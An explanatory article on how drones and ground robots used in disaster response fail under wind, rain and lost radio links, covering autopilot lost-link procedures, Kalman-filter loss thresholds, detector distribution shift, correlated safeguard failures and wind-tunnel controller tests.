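# Reliability of AI-enabled drones and robots in bad weather and with failing communications, and how simulated disasters test the people and machines together

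## What the machines, their links and their operators each do

Fire services, police forces and emergency agencies send drones and ground robots into disasters to look for survivors, map damage and enter places too dangerous for people. An *unmanned system* is one of these machines together with its control station and the radio link between them. Many of these systems now include *learned components*, which are software trained on example data, such as a program that marks people in aerial video. During a single disaster, wind and rain can exceed the aircraft's design limits, the local radio network may be down, and flooded streets look unlike the pictures in the training data.

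Anyone who has to rely on such a system needs to know why it fails in bad weather or with failing communications, what a staged disaster with real crews can reveal about it, and how much testing is enough before field use. The answers depend heavily on which jobs in a mission the machine, the communications link and the people each do.

### One search, from launch to report

Suppose a hurricane has flooded a riverside town, two residents are missing, and a small crew drives to the edge of the water. Murphy, in *Humans and Robots in Off-Normal Applications and Emergencies*, describes squads of a pilot, a visual observer who helps the pilot fly safely, and often a data manager who looks after the imagery.

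The pilot marks the search area on a tablet, and the control station sends the route to the drone over the *control link*, the radio connection that carries commands to the machine and its status back. Video may share that connection or use another. The drone then steers by satellite positioning (such as GPS) and its own motion sensors, so it can fly the whole route without further commands from the pilot. If it has obstacle avoidance, cameras or a laser rangefinder measure the distance to trees and walls, and onboard software stops the drone or steers it around them.

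Finding a person in the pictures is harder. In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) explain that from 100 metres or more a person covers only a few pixels, the onboard computer is small and drains the flight battery, and the radio can carry only a fraction of one video stream. Engineers therefore have to choose where the detector runs. A large model on the ground needs the video to arrive, while a small model on the drone needs almost no radio but has less computing power. Venkat and Anjali study a compromise in which the drone sends only the 16 most person-like patches of a frame, and a larger model on the ground scores them again. In any of these designs, someone has to set the score at which the operator gets an alert, and a lower setting catches more people but raises more false alarms.

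A drone also has to locate each casualty it detects. *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (Hughes, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built for the DARPA Triage Challenge, a US contest held in mock mass-casualty scenes. The software uses the drone's position and tilt to draw a line from the camera through the middle of the detection, and takes the point where the line meets the ground as the casualty's location. It treats a new detection within two metres of an earlier group of detections as the same casualty. A ground robot then goes to that location. When a user signals that the robot is in the right place, its sensors estimate pulse and breathing, and a *vision-language model*, a large model trained on images and text together, identifies injuries and describes the casualty in words.

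Researchers have also begun using language models to plan searches. In *A Joint LLM and Optimization Agent Solution for Drone Scheduling* (2026), a language-model agent assigns idle drones to squares of the search area. Each drone flies to the centre of its square, hovers, and counts the victims its detector finds. The agent starts a new round of assignments once it has at least one new count and enough idle drones, but a drone out of radio contact cannot provide a count or be available as an idle drone.

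Later the crew flies again to map the damage. Manzini, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment*, describe the workflow that crews in Florida and Missouri trained on. The drone photographs the ground from directly above, and a laptop stitches the pictures into an *orthomosaic*, a map in which every pixel has a latitude and longitude. The crew uploads the map or drives it to the nearest base on a memory card. There a data manager runs a machine-learning model that grades the damage to each known building. The data manager then checks the grades and passes them to the emergency managers.

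That check guards against two problems. Building outlines from public databases often sit a little to one side of the buildings in the imagery, so the model may grade a lawn instead of a building. The town may also differ from the places in the training data. This is called *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions a learned component was trained on and those it meets in use. The emergency managers usually have no direct contact with the flight crew or the data manager, so they are poorly placed to notice a bad grade.

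| Step | Radio link | Satellite positioning | Learned component | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan and send the route | Needed | Not needed | In some systems | Pilot chooses the area |
| Fly the route | Needed only for changes | Needed | Sometimes, for obstacle avoidance | Pilot and observer watch |
| Detect a person | Needed for alerts, and for pictures if a ground model scores them | Not needed | Needed | Operator judges the alert |
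| Mark the location | Needed to share it | Needed | Not needed | Responders act on it |
| Examine a casualty by robot | Needed for the user's signal and the report | Needed to find the casualty | Needed | User triggers the measurement; medics treat |
| Grade building damage | Needed, unless someone carries the data | Needed for the map | Needed | Data manager checks |

### How a link degrades

*Degraded communications* covers links that are slow, delayed, intermittent, jammed or lost, and each problem harms different steps of the search.

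Low bandwidth affects images before commands, because commands are much smaller. Shrinking images to send them faster can cause a distribution shift, in which a model receives data unlike its training data. *Challenges and Research Directions* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025) describes how the field team at Hurricane Helene shrank a map to send it sooner over a weak radio link, so the damage model received much coarser imagery than it had trained on.

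Delay matters most when a person steers by video. If a drone flies at 10 metres per second and the pilot's correction takes effect one second after the camera captures the scene, the drone travels 10 metres in that time. The same delay has little effect on a drone following a stored route.

Intermittent signal loss is common among buildings and hills. Reports can wait until the connection improves. In the system described by Hughes and colleagues, robots store their findings and exchange them when the radio connection is strong, passing data from robot to robot towards the base. Steering cannot wait, and control theory sets limits on how much data a steering loop can lose.

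Jamming means that other transmissions drown out the signal. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Pilot/Controller Glossary* (2026) uses the word for interference with satellite navigation, but here it also covers interference with the control link. Either can fail without the other, so a drone can lose its position while its pilot still has perfect contact, or the reverse.

A drone's communications link may fail completely in only one direction. The FAA glossary separates the uplink, which carries commands, from the downlink, which carries the aircraft's status. If only the downlink fails, the pilot can still send commands but receives no report of their effect.

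### Who decides when the link fails

In *teleoperation*, a person directly controls the machine's movements from a distance. Under *supervised autonomy*, the machine acts on its own while a person sets goals and can step in. Under *full autonomy*, it completes the task without human intervention. Some scales make finer distinctions. For example, the *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2008), from the US standards institute NIST, lists remote control, teleoperation, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous modes.

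An article in eVTOL News objects to such scales, arguing that a system either performs a task autonomously or has supervision, with nothing in between. A *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Panel (RPASP) Working Paper* proposes describing automation by the particular system and task instead. This is more useful for disaster work, because calling the whole aircraft "autonomous" hides which functions stop working without the operator. The drone over the flooded town holds its height with no help, follows its route under supervision, and relies on the operator to judge whether a pale shape is a person.

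People will probably remain involved even as the software improves. Murphy points out that many missions exist to give responders a live view of a place they cannot reach, and those missions need someone watching no matter how autonomous the machine is.

A lost link cuts off the operator for a while, and the machine makes any choice that cannot wait. Learned components make some of these choices, such as whether to swerve around a branch. The rest follow a *lost-link procedure*, which someone set before take-off without knowing where the drone would be or how the wind would be blowing when the radio failed. The FAA uses "lost link" only when the aircraft then carries out a predictable or planned manoeuvre. Otherwise, the term is *flyaway*.

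PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, the manual of a widely used open-source autopilot, gives a representative list of actions:

- Ignore the loss, or send a warning and carry on.
- Hold: a multicopter hovers, and a fixed-wing aircraft circles.
- Return to the home position.
- Land at the present position.
- Disarm, which stops the motors at once.
- Terminate the flight, which shuts off the controllers and can release a parachute.

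If the pilot is flying by hand and the signal drops, the PX4 autopilot keeps applying the last stick position until a timeout expires. For most failures, it then holds for a set delay before acting. A long delay can keep a brief dropout from interrupting the mission, but it also uses battery power. If several safeguards trigger together, the autopilot takes the most severe action among them.

The return procedure requires a valid global position and a valid home point. Without them, PX4 falls back to landing, which needs only a local position estimate. If a multicopter lacks that too, it descends. A crew that chose "return" is therefore relying on satellite positioning to keep working through whatever disrupted the radio.

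Ground robots can handle a lost link more easily than drones because they can stop without falling. According to *Rover Failsafes*, ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, can be set to do nothing, return, hold position or continue the mission. By default, it treats the ground station as lost after five seconds without a signal. Stopping can still cause harm if the robot blocks a stairwell or sits in rising water.

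Autopilot logic of this sort is a simple *run-time monitor*, a checkable program that watches a more complex one as it runs and switches to a safe action when a limit is crossed. It can react only to limits someone has set. PX4, for example, has a safeguard for high wind, but it takes no action by default.

### Four ways weather gets in

A drone or robot's *operating envelope* is the range of wind, rain, temperature, visibility and link quality in which its maker says it can operate. Weather can push a mission outside this range in several ways.

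Bad weather affects a drone's lift and batteries first. Ice spoils the shape of the propellers, cold batteries deliver less energy, and gusts make the motors work harder. Steady wind can make the flight home much longer than the flight out. A drone with an airspeed of 15 metres per second takes two minutes to fly 3 kilometres with a 10-metre-per-second tailwind, but ten minutes to fly back against it. If the drone loses its link and has to return, it may not have enough battery, even if the distance looked safe on the map.

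Drops on a camera lens blur the image, and fog, smoke or dust washes it out. Under the standard scattering model, the contrast between a person and the ground falls as e^(−βd), where d is the distance through the haze and β increases with its density. *AegisBench* (2026), a test of person detectors on artificially degraded images, uses this model for smoke and dust. It also notes that a frame in which the detector missed a person looks the same to the operator as an empty frame that was searched correctly.

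Bad weather can also disrupt radio communications. Heavy rain weakens some satellite links, and storms take down masts and power lines. Manzini and colleagues report that the Florida teams at Hurricanes Debby and Helene depended on Starlink satellites and FirstNet, a mobile network for emergency services.

Cold, noise, protective masks and lack of sleep reduce the crew's attention even when the flying is routine, according to Murphy. A tired pilot may also be slower to notice the lost-link indicator. *Lost Link*, a CAP Drone Wiki guide for small-drone crews, tells them to check that indicator before calling out "Lost Link" to everyone nearby.

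One storm can cause all of these problems within the same ten minutes. Engineers call an event that disables several safeguards at once a *common cause*. If two safeguards each fail once in a hundred missions and the failures are independent, both will fail on one mission in ten thousand. If the same wind disables both, the figure may be close to one in a hundred.

### Staged disasters and other evidence

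A *staged disaster* is a physical mock-up with props, actors or manikins, where real machines and crews work in real weather. A *computer simulation* calculates the machine, its surroundings or both. Practitioners sometimes call either one a "simulation", which causes confusion. Computer simulation is cheap and lets engineers repeat a failure at will, but they need to check its settings. PX4's *Simulate Failsafes* warns that some safeguards are off by default in its software simulator to make it easier to use. Both staged disasters and computer simulations can include a *stress test*, which deliberately adds failures or harsh conditions to find where performance breaks down.

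A staged disaster is worth running because it tests the *human-machine team*, the people and machines that share a task and depend on each other's work. The test measures their joint result, such as casualties found and treated in time. A better detector can make that result worse if its extra alerts overwhelm the operator.

Each kind of evidence helps with a different part of the problem. Theory can show what no design could achieve under stated assumptions, but not whether a real storm meets those assumptions. Controlled tests of machines and laboratory studies of teams can identify a cause because they change one thing at a time. The machine tests usually involve no tired crew or waiting casualty, and the team studies often use volunteers and simulated robots. Contests put different machines through the same course under the same radio limits, but the entrants prepare for that course.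 Exercises with medics and emergency crews expose faulty handovers and slow uploads. They provide less evidence about a damage model because most of the buildings the drones fly over are intact, as Manzini and colleagues argue from their own exercise. Records of real disasters and accidents reflect real conditions, but they have missing data and no comparison group. They also rarely include the number of flights on which nothing went wrong, which is needed to calculate a failure rate.

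## What theory predicts about lost links and unfamiliar conditions

Control theorists have worked out how many sensor readings a controller can lose before its estimate of the machine's state becomes useless. No comparable result exists for a person detector in weather that was missing from its training data, and theory about that case mostly shows which guarantees are impossible.

### How many readings a controller can lose

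A controller uses an estimate of its machine's position and tilt, usually made by a *Kalman filter*, a program that alternates between two steps. It predicts the next state from a model of the motion, which increases the uncertainty, then corrects the prediction with a new sensor reading, which reduces the uncertainty. If the reading is lost on a radio link, the filter can only predict.

Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues (2004), in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, studied how much loss such a filter can tolerate. In their simplest case, a single quantity x changes at each time step according to

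x(t+1) = a·x(t) + w(t)

where w is random noise with variance Q. If a is greater than 1, the system is unstable: any error grows by the factor a at every step, like the lean of a broomstick balanced on a palm. Each reading arrives with probability λ, independently of the others.

Let P be the variance of the prediction error. When a reading fails to arrive, P becomes a²P + Q. When one does arrive, P falls to a level that depends mainly on the sensor's own noise, however large it was before. On average, then, each step multiplies P by (1 − λ)a² and adds a bounded amount. The average stays finite only if that multiplier is below 1, which gives the condition

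λ > 1 − 1/a²

A system with a = 1.2 needs more than about 31% of its readings, and one with a = 2 needs more than 75%. For a machine with several interacting quantities, applying the same formula to the largest growth factor gives only a minimum for the threshold, which can be higher depending on what the sensors measure.

The filter in this result weights each new reading according to the uncertainty that has built up since the last one. Simpler filters give every reading the same weight and tolerate less loss. For a system with a = 1.25, the threshold is 36% of readings arriving, but a fixed-weight filter tuned for a perfect link needs about 45%, according to a formula that Sinopoli and colleagues derive.

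An estimate with an infinite average squared error can still be good for much of the flight and only very occasionally terrible. In a later paper with the same main title, *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, Kar, Sinopoli and Moura (2009) proved that the uncertainty settles into a stable statistical pattern at any arrival probability above zero. Well below the threshold, that pattern has no finite average. For example, if a = 2 and the link loses half its readings, a run of n losses has probability (1/2)ⁿ but multiplies the squared error by 4ⁿ, so each extra loss doubles the contribution to the average.

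The text of the 2004 paper compares simulated runs at arrival probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, on either side of the 0.36 threshold, and reports errors about a thousand times smaller at 0.4. But the plots are labeled 0.1 and 0.15, and the errors fit those labels. The worse run has errors on the order of 100,000. At an arrival probability of 0.3, errors that large would take around 50 losses in a row, which has almost no chance of happening in the 500 steps plotted. Both runs were probably far below the threshold, and a run just below it would have looked unremarkable.

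The threshold also depends on how error is measured. *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* (2009) shows that the expected squared error and the expected absolute error have different critical probabilities. When only one quantity is being estimated, the critical probability for absolute error is 1 − 1/a, so with a = 2 just over half the readings would be enough. In *Kalman Filtering Over a Packet-Dropping Network*, Shi, Epstein and Murray (2010) calculate the probability that the uncertainty stays below a chosen limit, rather than its average. That is closer to what a crew needs, since a drone hovering three metres from a wall has a definite limit on acceptable error.

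In disaster work, the most worrying assumption is that messages are lost independently, because a drone that flies behind a building loses every message until it comes out again. Mo and Sinopoli (2012), in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, extend the theory to a *Gilbert–Elliott channel*, a model in which the link switches at random between a good state and a bad one. Suppose that nothing gets through in the bad state, and that a bad link has a 90% chance of still being bad at the next step. The condition for a finite average squared error is then 0.9a² < 1, and a system with a = 1.2 fails it, because 0.9 × 1.44 is about 1.3. It fails even if bad spells are so rare that 95% of readings arrive overall, whereas 31% would be enough if losses were independent. A crew that knows only the link's average delivery rate should therefore also ask how long the outages last.

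### Why a drone does not fall when the radio fails

A related result, the *data-rate theorem*, says how many bits a digital link must carry to stabilise a system. The bits per time step must exceed the sum of log₂|aᵢ| over all the growth factors aᵢ larger than 1 (the unstable eigenvalues). To see why, suppose the controller knows only that the state lies in a certain interval. Each step stretches the interval by a factor of a, while R bits from the sensor narrow it to one of 2ᴿ equal parts. The interval therefore shrinks only if 2ᴿ is larger than a.

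With a = 2 the link has to carry more than one bit per step, and with a = 1.2 about a quarter of a bit. A machine with both kinds of instability needs about 1.26 bits per step, or 63 bits per second at 50 steps per second. Video takes millions of bits per second. The theorem gives the minimum for any coding scheme, but it ignores delay and transmission errors, so real links need more. Even so, low bandwidth seldom stops a machine from balancing, and late or missing data is a more likely cause.

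Drones avoid most of this problem by handling the unstable part of the control on board. A multicopter soon tips over without constant correction, but the gyroscopes, processor and motors that make the correction are all wired together on the aircraft. Sinopoli and colleagues mention this kind of arrangement, in which local readings are available at every step and distant ones come irregularly, as a way to improve on their model. Once the onboard loops hold the drone steady, the part of the system that runs through the radio has no growth factor above 1, so the sum in the data-rate theorem and the threshold 1 − 1/a² are both zero. The aircraft stays up without the radio, though the crew still needs it for pictures and new instructions.

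The limits apply again whenever an unstable or fast-changing control loop runs through the link. This happens when a pilot steers a drone between trees by video, or when a base-station computer tracks an indoor robot with fixed cameras and sends it steering commands.

### Drift and the flight home

A drone that loses satellite positioning can fall back on *dead reckoning*, adding its measured motion to its last known position. Position is a borderline case because the errors then grow, but not exponentially. If an accelerometer has a constant bias b, the velocity error after t seconds is bt and the position error is ½bt². A bias of 0.05 m/s² puts the drone 2.5 metres off after 10 seconds and 90 metres off after 60.

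Even with a good accelerometer, an error of 0.3 degrees in the drone's estimate of its own tilt has the same effect as a bias of that size, because a small part of gravity then appears as sideways acceleration. A downward camera that measures speed over the ground greatly slows the drift, since a constant speed error of 0.2 m/s adds up to only 12 metres in a minute. But the camera needs visible texture below it, which fog, smoke or open floodwater can take away.

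Larger aircraft carry better instruments. *Stochastically Optimal Hierarchical Control for Long-Endurance UAVs Under Communication Degradation* (2026) quotes drift rates for inertial units of 0.1 to 1.0 nautical miles (roughly 185 to 1,850 metres) per hour. Its main idea is to plan routes through areas likely to have a usable signal. It reports an average mission duration of 18.2 days with this method, against 5.3 days for the comparison. Those figures come from computer simulations, although one passage describes the flight hours as real-world. They are also inconsistent, because 54,686 hours over 2,430 missions is less than 23 hours per mission. Steering towards signal may well be sensible for a disaster drone, but this paper is weak evidence of how much it helps.

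A drone that has lost its link may also have to fly home against the wind. The flight takes d/(V − W), where d is the distance, V the airspeed and W the headwind, so the time rises steeply as the headwind approaches the airspeed. The drone in the earlier example, 3 kilometres out with an airspeed of 15 m/s, needs 300 seconds against a 5 m/s headwind, 600 against 10 m/s and 1,500 against 13 m/s, and it cannot get home against 15 m/s.

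Suppose the battery lasts 20 minutes and the wind is 10 m/s. After the two-minute outbound leg, 18 minutes remain and the flight home takes 10 minutes, so the drone has 8 minutes to search and to hover in case the link recovers. If the wind rises to 13 m/s during that time, the return takes 25 minutes. A drone set to "return home" will then fly upwind until its battery runs out, quite possibly over the water. It would have been better to land immediately on a flat roof or continue downwind to a second landing site.

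"Return home" is therefore the right lost-link procedure only while the remaining battery time exceeds d/(V − W) plus a reserve. An autopilot with a wind estimate can check this in flight, but it also needs an alternative that someone chose before take-off. If satellite positioning has failed too, the drone cannot find its way home without some other way to navigate. Ten minutes of dead reckoning with the 0.05 m/s² bias produces a 9-kilometre error, three times the distance home.

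### Why low error in training is no guarantee

The learned components have no formula like 1 − 1/a². Let P be the distribution of scenes and correct answers in training, and Q the distribution in use. Training lowers a detector's error rate under P, and ordinary testing measures that rate, but neither limits the detector's error rate under Q.

Suppose two detectors give identical answers on every scene that P can produce, but opposite answers on scenes of people in heavy smoke, which P never produces. No amount of data from P can show which detector is right about the smoke scenes. Any guarantee about Q therefore requires an assumption about how Q is related to P.

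One such assumption is that the correct answer for a given image is the same in training and in use, and that no image is more than B times as common in use as in training. The error rate in use is then at most B times the error rate in training. Suppose 5% of the training images came from storms and the mission takes place entirely in a similar storm, making storm images 20 times as common as in training. A detector with 1% error in training could be wrong on 20% of them, because all its mistakes in training may have been on storm images. If the training data contained no storms, B is infinite, so the bound is useless.

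Another bound needs no such assumption. The error rate under Q is at most the error rate under P plus the *total variation distance* between P and Q, which is the largest difference between any event's probability under P and its probability under Q. But rain changes nearly every pixel of an image, so the distance between dry and rainy images is close to 1. The bound is then of little use, since an error rate cannot exceed 1.

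These are worst cases, and real detectors often do better. Rain leaves most outlines in place, so a detector trained in dry weather may cope with drizzle. But engineers have to measure this for each detector and each kind of rain. The survey *UAVs Meet Agentic AI* (2025) reports that learned models on drones often fail to generalise to unseen weather and terrain.

### Confidence scores and warning flags

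An operator might hope that the detector's confidence would at least drop in strange conditions. The usual confidence score comes from the *softmax* function, which converts a network's raw scores z₁, z₂ and so on into shares that add up to 1:

confidence in category i = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + …)

The function only compares the categories it is given. If those are "person" and "background", their percentages add up to 100% even for an object unlike anything in the training data. A modest lead in raw score also produces high confidence, with a lead of 2 giving 88% and a lead of 4 giving 98%.

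Raw scores can keep growing outside the range of the training data. In a simplified example, a thermal-camera detector's score for "person" rises with the heat of an object. If body heat gives "person" a lead of 2, a metal roof in full sun might give it a lead of 4, making the detector more confident about the roof than about any real person. Fog can cause the opposite mistake. A person in fog can look as grey as an empty field, and the detector reports "background" with high confidence.

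Engineers can *calibrate* the scores, so that detections marked 90% are right 90% of the time on a test set. That 90% is an average over the weather in the test set, and it may not hold in other weather, for the same reason that the error rate may not. Other methods measure disagreement between repeated answers. Monte Carlo dropout, for example, runs the network several times with different parts switched off, and widely varying answers suggest an unfamiliar image. *UAVs Meet Agentic AI* points out that this takes more computation than a small drone can easily spare, and that many models give no measure of uncertainty at all.

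*Out-of-distribution detection* is a separate test for unfamiliar inputs. It scores how unusual each image is and flags those above a set threshold. Engineers can guarantee only its approximate false-alarm rate. If they set the threshold so that 5% of familiar images exceed it, about 5% of future familiar images will too. On 1,000 familiar frames, that means around 50 false flags, which is already a lot for one operator.

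Methods that flag unfamiliar images can't guarantee catching any minimum share of them, because an image may be unusual in a way that the score doesn't measure. The share caught is at most the false-alarm rate plus the total variation distance between P and Q, the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar images. A flag also doesn't establish whether the person detector is wrong. The detector may correctly identify a person in light snow, even if it was never trained on such images, and may miss someone half-buried in rubble on a sunny day. Flags are still useful if someone has decided how to respond to them. When the link is down, a sensible response is for the drone to mark the area as unsearched so that the crew can send someone else.

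Checking several frames for a person may help less than it appears to. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) analyses a neural network that detects a sign, and treats each missed image as a random failure with a constant probability. Under that assumption, a detector that misses a person in 10% of frames would miss the same person in five consecutive frames only once in 100,000 times. The paper also describes a worst case in which the network fails on a whole sequence. Haze could plausibly cause this, because haze that hides someone in the first frame will probably hide them in the next four.

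### One storm and three safeguards

Haze across five frames is a small common cause of failure, and a storm can be a much larger one. An aircraft might have three safeguards, any one of which can save it: a pilot on the radio link, an automatic return by satellite positioning, and an emergency landing guided by a camera. If each fails on 1% of missions and the failures are independent, all three fail together on 0.01³ of missions, or one in a million.

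Now suppose that 5% of missions take place in storms, that each safeguard fails on 20% of those, and that none ever fails in good weather. Each safeguard still fails on 1% of missions overall (0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01), the same rate as before. But all three now fail together on 0.05 × 0.20³ of missions, or 4 in 10,000, which is 400 times the independent figure. This calculation still treats the failures as independent within a storm. If every failure comes from an event that disables all three, the joint rate is 1 in 100.

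| Assumption about failures | Three safeguards all fail | Four safeguards all fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of each other | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 |
| Only in storms, but independent within a storm | 4 in 10,000 | 8 in 100,000 |
| Only in storms, and always all at once | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

A fourth safeguard of the same kind makes the system 100 times safer on the first assumption, 5 times safer on the second and no safer on the third. On the second assumption, the crew could get the same factor of 5 by cancelling four out of five storm flights, although those may be the flights that matter most. A fourth safeguard with a different weakness would help more. If it failed on 1% of missions regardless of the weather, the rate at which all the safeguards fail together would drop from 4 in 10,000 to 4 in a million.

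Fair-weather testing cannot show that the second or third assumption is true, because under both, safeguards never fail in fair weather. Crews would have to test in enough storms to see failures that are rare even in storms.

### What recent reliability models assume

To estimate the reliability of a whole mission, engineers have to combine the probabilities for many parts like these. A *reliability block diagram* places parts in series if the mission needs all of them, and in parallel if it needs only one. Engineers multiply the probabilities of success for parts in series, and the probabilities of failure for parts in parallel. The basic form of the diagram assumes that parts fail independently, so it gives a one-in-a-million chance that all three safeguards fail.

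A *Bayesian network* can represent the storm. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) describes it as a diagram of variables in which an arrow from one to another means the first directly influences the second. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of states of the variables that point to it. With arrows from "storm" to all three safeguards, the network gives 4 in 10,000, but someone has to enter the 5% and the 20%.

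*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled UAVs* (Illiashenko, Ivanchenko and colleagues, 2026), published in the journal *Drones*, combines the two methods in a model of drone missions at chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive incidents. The model divides each mission into five tasks: sensing the environment, understanding the situation, coping with interference to sensors and communications, avoiding hazards and restricted zones, and carrying out the intervention. It estimates how the performance of AI-based perception affects mission success, allowing for bad conditions and degraded communications. The paper evaluates the model analytically, using scenarios, and leaves experimental validation to future work. The model may be a good way to compare designs under stated inputs, but its success rates are not yet evidence about real flights.

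*Availability of drone mission with binary decision diagram based on uncertain data* (Zaitseva, Rabcan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a drone mission that collects data at eight checkpoints to assess forest-fire risk. Experts supplied the success probability of each checkpoint and judged whether the mission would succeed for 150 of the 256 possible combinations of working and failed checkpoints. A learning algorithm turned those judgements into a logic diagram, from which the paper calculates a 0.992 probability of mission success. The paper gives enough detail to check a result by hand.

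That figure can't be right. Zaitseva and colleagues say that the mission fails whenever the first checkpoint fails, and they give that checkpoint a success probability of 0.90, so the mission can succeed at most 90% of the time, whatever happens at the other seven. Their 94% accuracy figure does not support the result, because it measures agreement with 50 further expert judgements and involves no flights. The calculation also treats the checkpoints as independent, although one drone visits them in a single fire season and probably in similar smoke and wind.

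Other models also get many of their numbers from judgement. *Bridging Intuition and Data*, which models drone swarms, converts weights chosen by experts into the probability tables of a Bayesian network. *A Hierarchical Quantitative Risk Assessment Framework for Evaluating Performance and Resilience* (2026) has assessors compare risks to a delivery drone two at a time on a scale from 1 to 9. Weather and power rank among the largest contributors, which is plausible, but the ranking is based on the assessors' comparisons rather than a count of failures. *A Bayesian Network Augmentation of JARUS SORA 2.5* (2026) adds a Bayesian network to SORA, an established procedure for assessing the risk of a drone operation, and leaves validation on operational data for later.

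The reliability of the learned component is particularly hard to quantify. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) models confidence in a neural network as depending on the quality of its data, the uncertainty of its predictions, the adequacy of its testing and whether it is working inside its operating envelope. All of these plausibly matter, but nobody can count adequate testing the way they can count failed motors.

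*A Novel MDP Decomposition Framework for Scalable UAV Mission Planning* (2025) takes the fault probabilities in its flight planner from experiments on worn actuators, the parts that move a drone's controls, and assumes that faults occur independently of changes in mission priorities. That assumption is doubtful in a disaster, because the storm that strains the actuators may also flood a new street and make it the most urgent place to search. Another Bayesian network, in *analysing the risks of an unmanned aircraft accident near airport*, links twelve factors to drone accidents and incidents, among them communication failure, electromagnetic interference and adverse weather. These links help modellers decide which dependencies to include, but they do not provide the failure rates.

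The failure rates a crew assumes can change what it concludes when a robot goes silent. *Behaviorally Adaptive Multi-Robot Hazard Localization in Failure-Prone, Communication-Denied Environments* (Srivastava, Suresh and Nieto-Granda, 2025) describes a way to plan searches for robots that have no radio contact. The base learns only whether each robot comes back, and it uses that to update a map of likely hazards. The update depends on the chance that a hazard destroys a robot and the chance that a robot breaks down on safe ground, both of which are settings in the paper's simulations.

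In a simplified case with one location, the base starts with a 50% belief that there is a hazard, which would destroy a robot 70% of the time. If robots break down on safe ground 1% of the time in dry weather, a missing robot raises the belief to 99%. If rain and mud have raised the breakdown rate to 30%, a missing robot should raise the belief only to 70%. A base that still uses the dry-weather rate will mark safe ground as almost certainly dangerous when a robot breaks down there.

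## Controlled tests of machines in bad weather and without a link

Storms vary, so engineers compare flight controllers using fans or a wind tunnel, where they can repeat nearly the same wind for every flight. They can also cut a radio link at a moment they choose.

Wind speed alone is a poor measure of how hard a wind test was. The drag force on a hovering drone is ½ρC·v², where ρ is air density, v is wind speed and C is the drone's drag area. *GustPilot* (Habel, Khan and colleagues, 2026) simulates a 50-gram drone with a drag area of 0.012 square metres. A 3.5 m/s wind pushes on this drone with a force of about 18% of its weight, a 7 m/s wind with 73%, and a 12 m/s wind with more than twice its weight. Holding still in the 12 m/s wind would require a thrust of about 2.4 times the drone's weight. The similar 39-gram drone in *Dynamics-Invariant Quadrotor Control using Scale-Aware Deep Reinforcement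 Learning* (2025) can produce only 1.9 times its weight, so no software could keep it in place in that wind.

### Learning to fly in wind

An ordinary autopilot corrects for wind after the fact. The wind pushes the drone off its path, the controller measures the error, and only then does it tilt the aircraft against the wind. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, reduced that lag with a learned model of how air pushes on the drone. Their method has four steps:

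1. The drone flies random paths in six different winds, for 12 minutes in total. Engineers then calculate the force at each moment that the standard physics model leaves unexplained.
2. They train a neural network, φ, that takes in the drone's velocity, tilt and motor commands and gives out a short list of numbers describing the effect of the air. A second network tries to guess from those numbers which wind the data came from, and the training penalises φ whenever the guess is right. This leaves φ with what all the winds have in common.
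3. In flight, φ stays fixed. The controller estimates the wind's force as φ·a, and keeps adjusting only the weights a, using both the error in the predicted force and the drone's distance from its path.
4. The controller cancels the estimated force by commanding an equal and opposite one.

Suppose φ is a single number, equal to 2 for the drone's current motion, and the sensors show a wind force of 1.4 newtons. The controller adjusts its weight to 0.7. If the drone then turns sharply and φ rises to 3, the controller immediately predicts a force of 2.1 newtons. A controller that only tracked the latest force would still be correcting for 1.4 newtons.

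In a wind tunnel at the California Institute of Technology, with winds of up to 12.1 m/s, the drone's average tracking error was 66% lower than with a conventional nonlinear controller, and 42% and 35% lower than with two adaptive controllers that estimate the unexplained force directly. When O'Connell and colleagues replaced φ with a constant, their controller did about as well as those two, so the learned model probably accounts for most of the gain over them. They also flew the drone through gates only slightly wider than itself, and outdoors using only its own sensors. They proved a limit on how far an imperfect model can throw the drone off its path, but this does not prevent a collision if the path itself runs too close to a wall.

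Later work has therefore added route choice. Habel and colleagues used *reinforcement learning* (trial and error in simulation, with a score for each attempt) to train a program to steer a small drone through gates. The program chooses a velocity, and a hand-designed controller, INDI, carries it out. INDI measures the drone's acceleration, compares it with the target, and adds the difference to the thrust, so it needs no model of the wind.

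Across 80 real experiments with fan winds of up to 3.5 m/s, this combination of a learned velocity planner and an INDI controller had an average success rate of 94.6%, against 36.0% for the baseline. The planner had trained with one gate and one fan, but it coped with up to six gates and four fans. The baseline also used a learned velocity planner, but paired it with a PID controller, the common type in off-the-shelf autopilots. Much of the improvement therefore came from the INDI controller, which involves no learning. The controller in *Dynamics-Invariant Quadrotor Control using Scale-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* is learned and also did well, with an average tracking error only 1.6 centimetres higher in gusts of up to 2.5 m/s. But its position was tracked by cameras around the room, which a disaster site would not have.

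*WAND* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) moved closer to disaster conditions by flying a drone among obstacles while it located itself by lidar, a laser rangefinder. A small network estimates the push of the wind from the last ten readings of thrust, tilt, acceleration and velocity, which cover a third of a second. The system subtracts this push from the commanded acceleration, much as Neural-Fly does, and passes the estimate to the program that chooses the route. During training, that program lost points for leaving too little room downwind of the drone.

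In simulation, the second use made a large difference on one difficult course. With a 7.5 m/s crosswind from one side, the full system succeeded in all 20 trials, while a version that only cancelled the wind's push succeeded in 12. With the wind reversed, the full system again succeeded in all 20, and the simpler version crashed every time. Across 12 more varied settings, the average gain was much smaller, at 8.3 percentage points.

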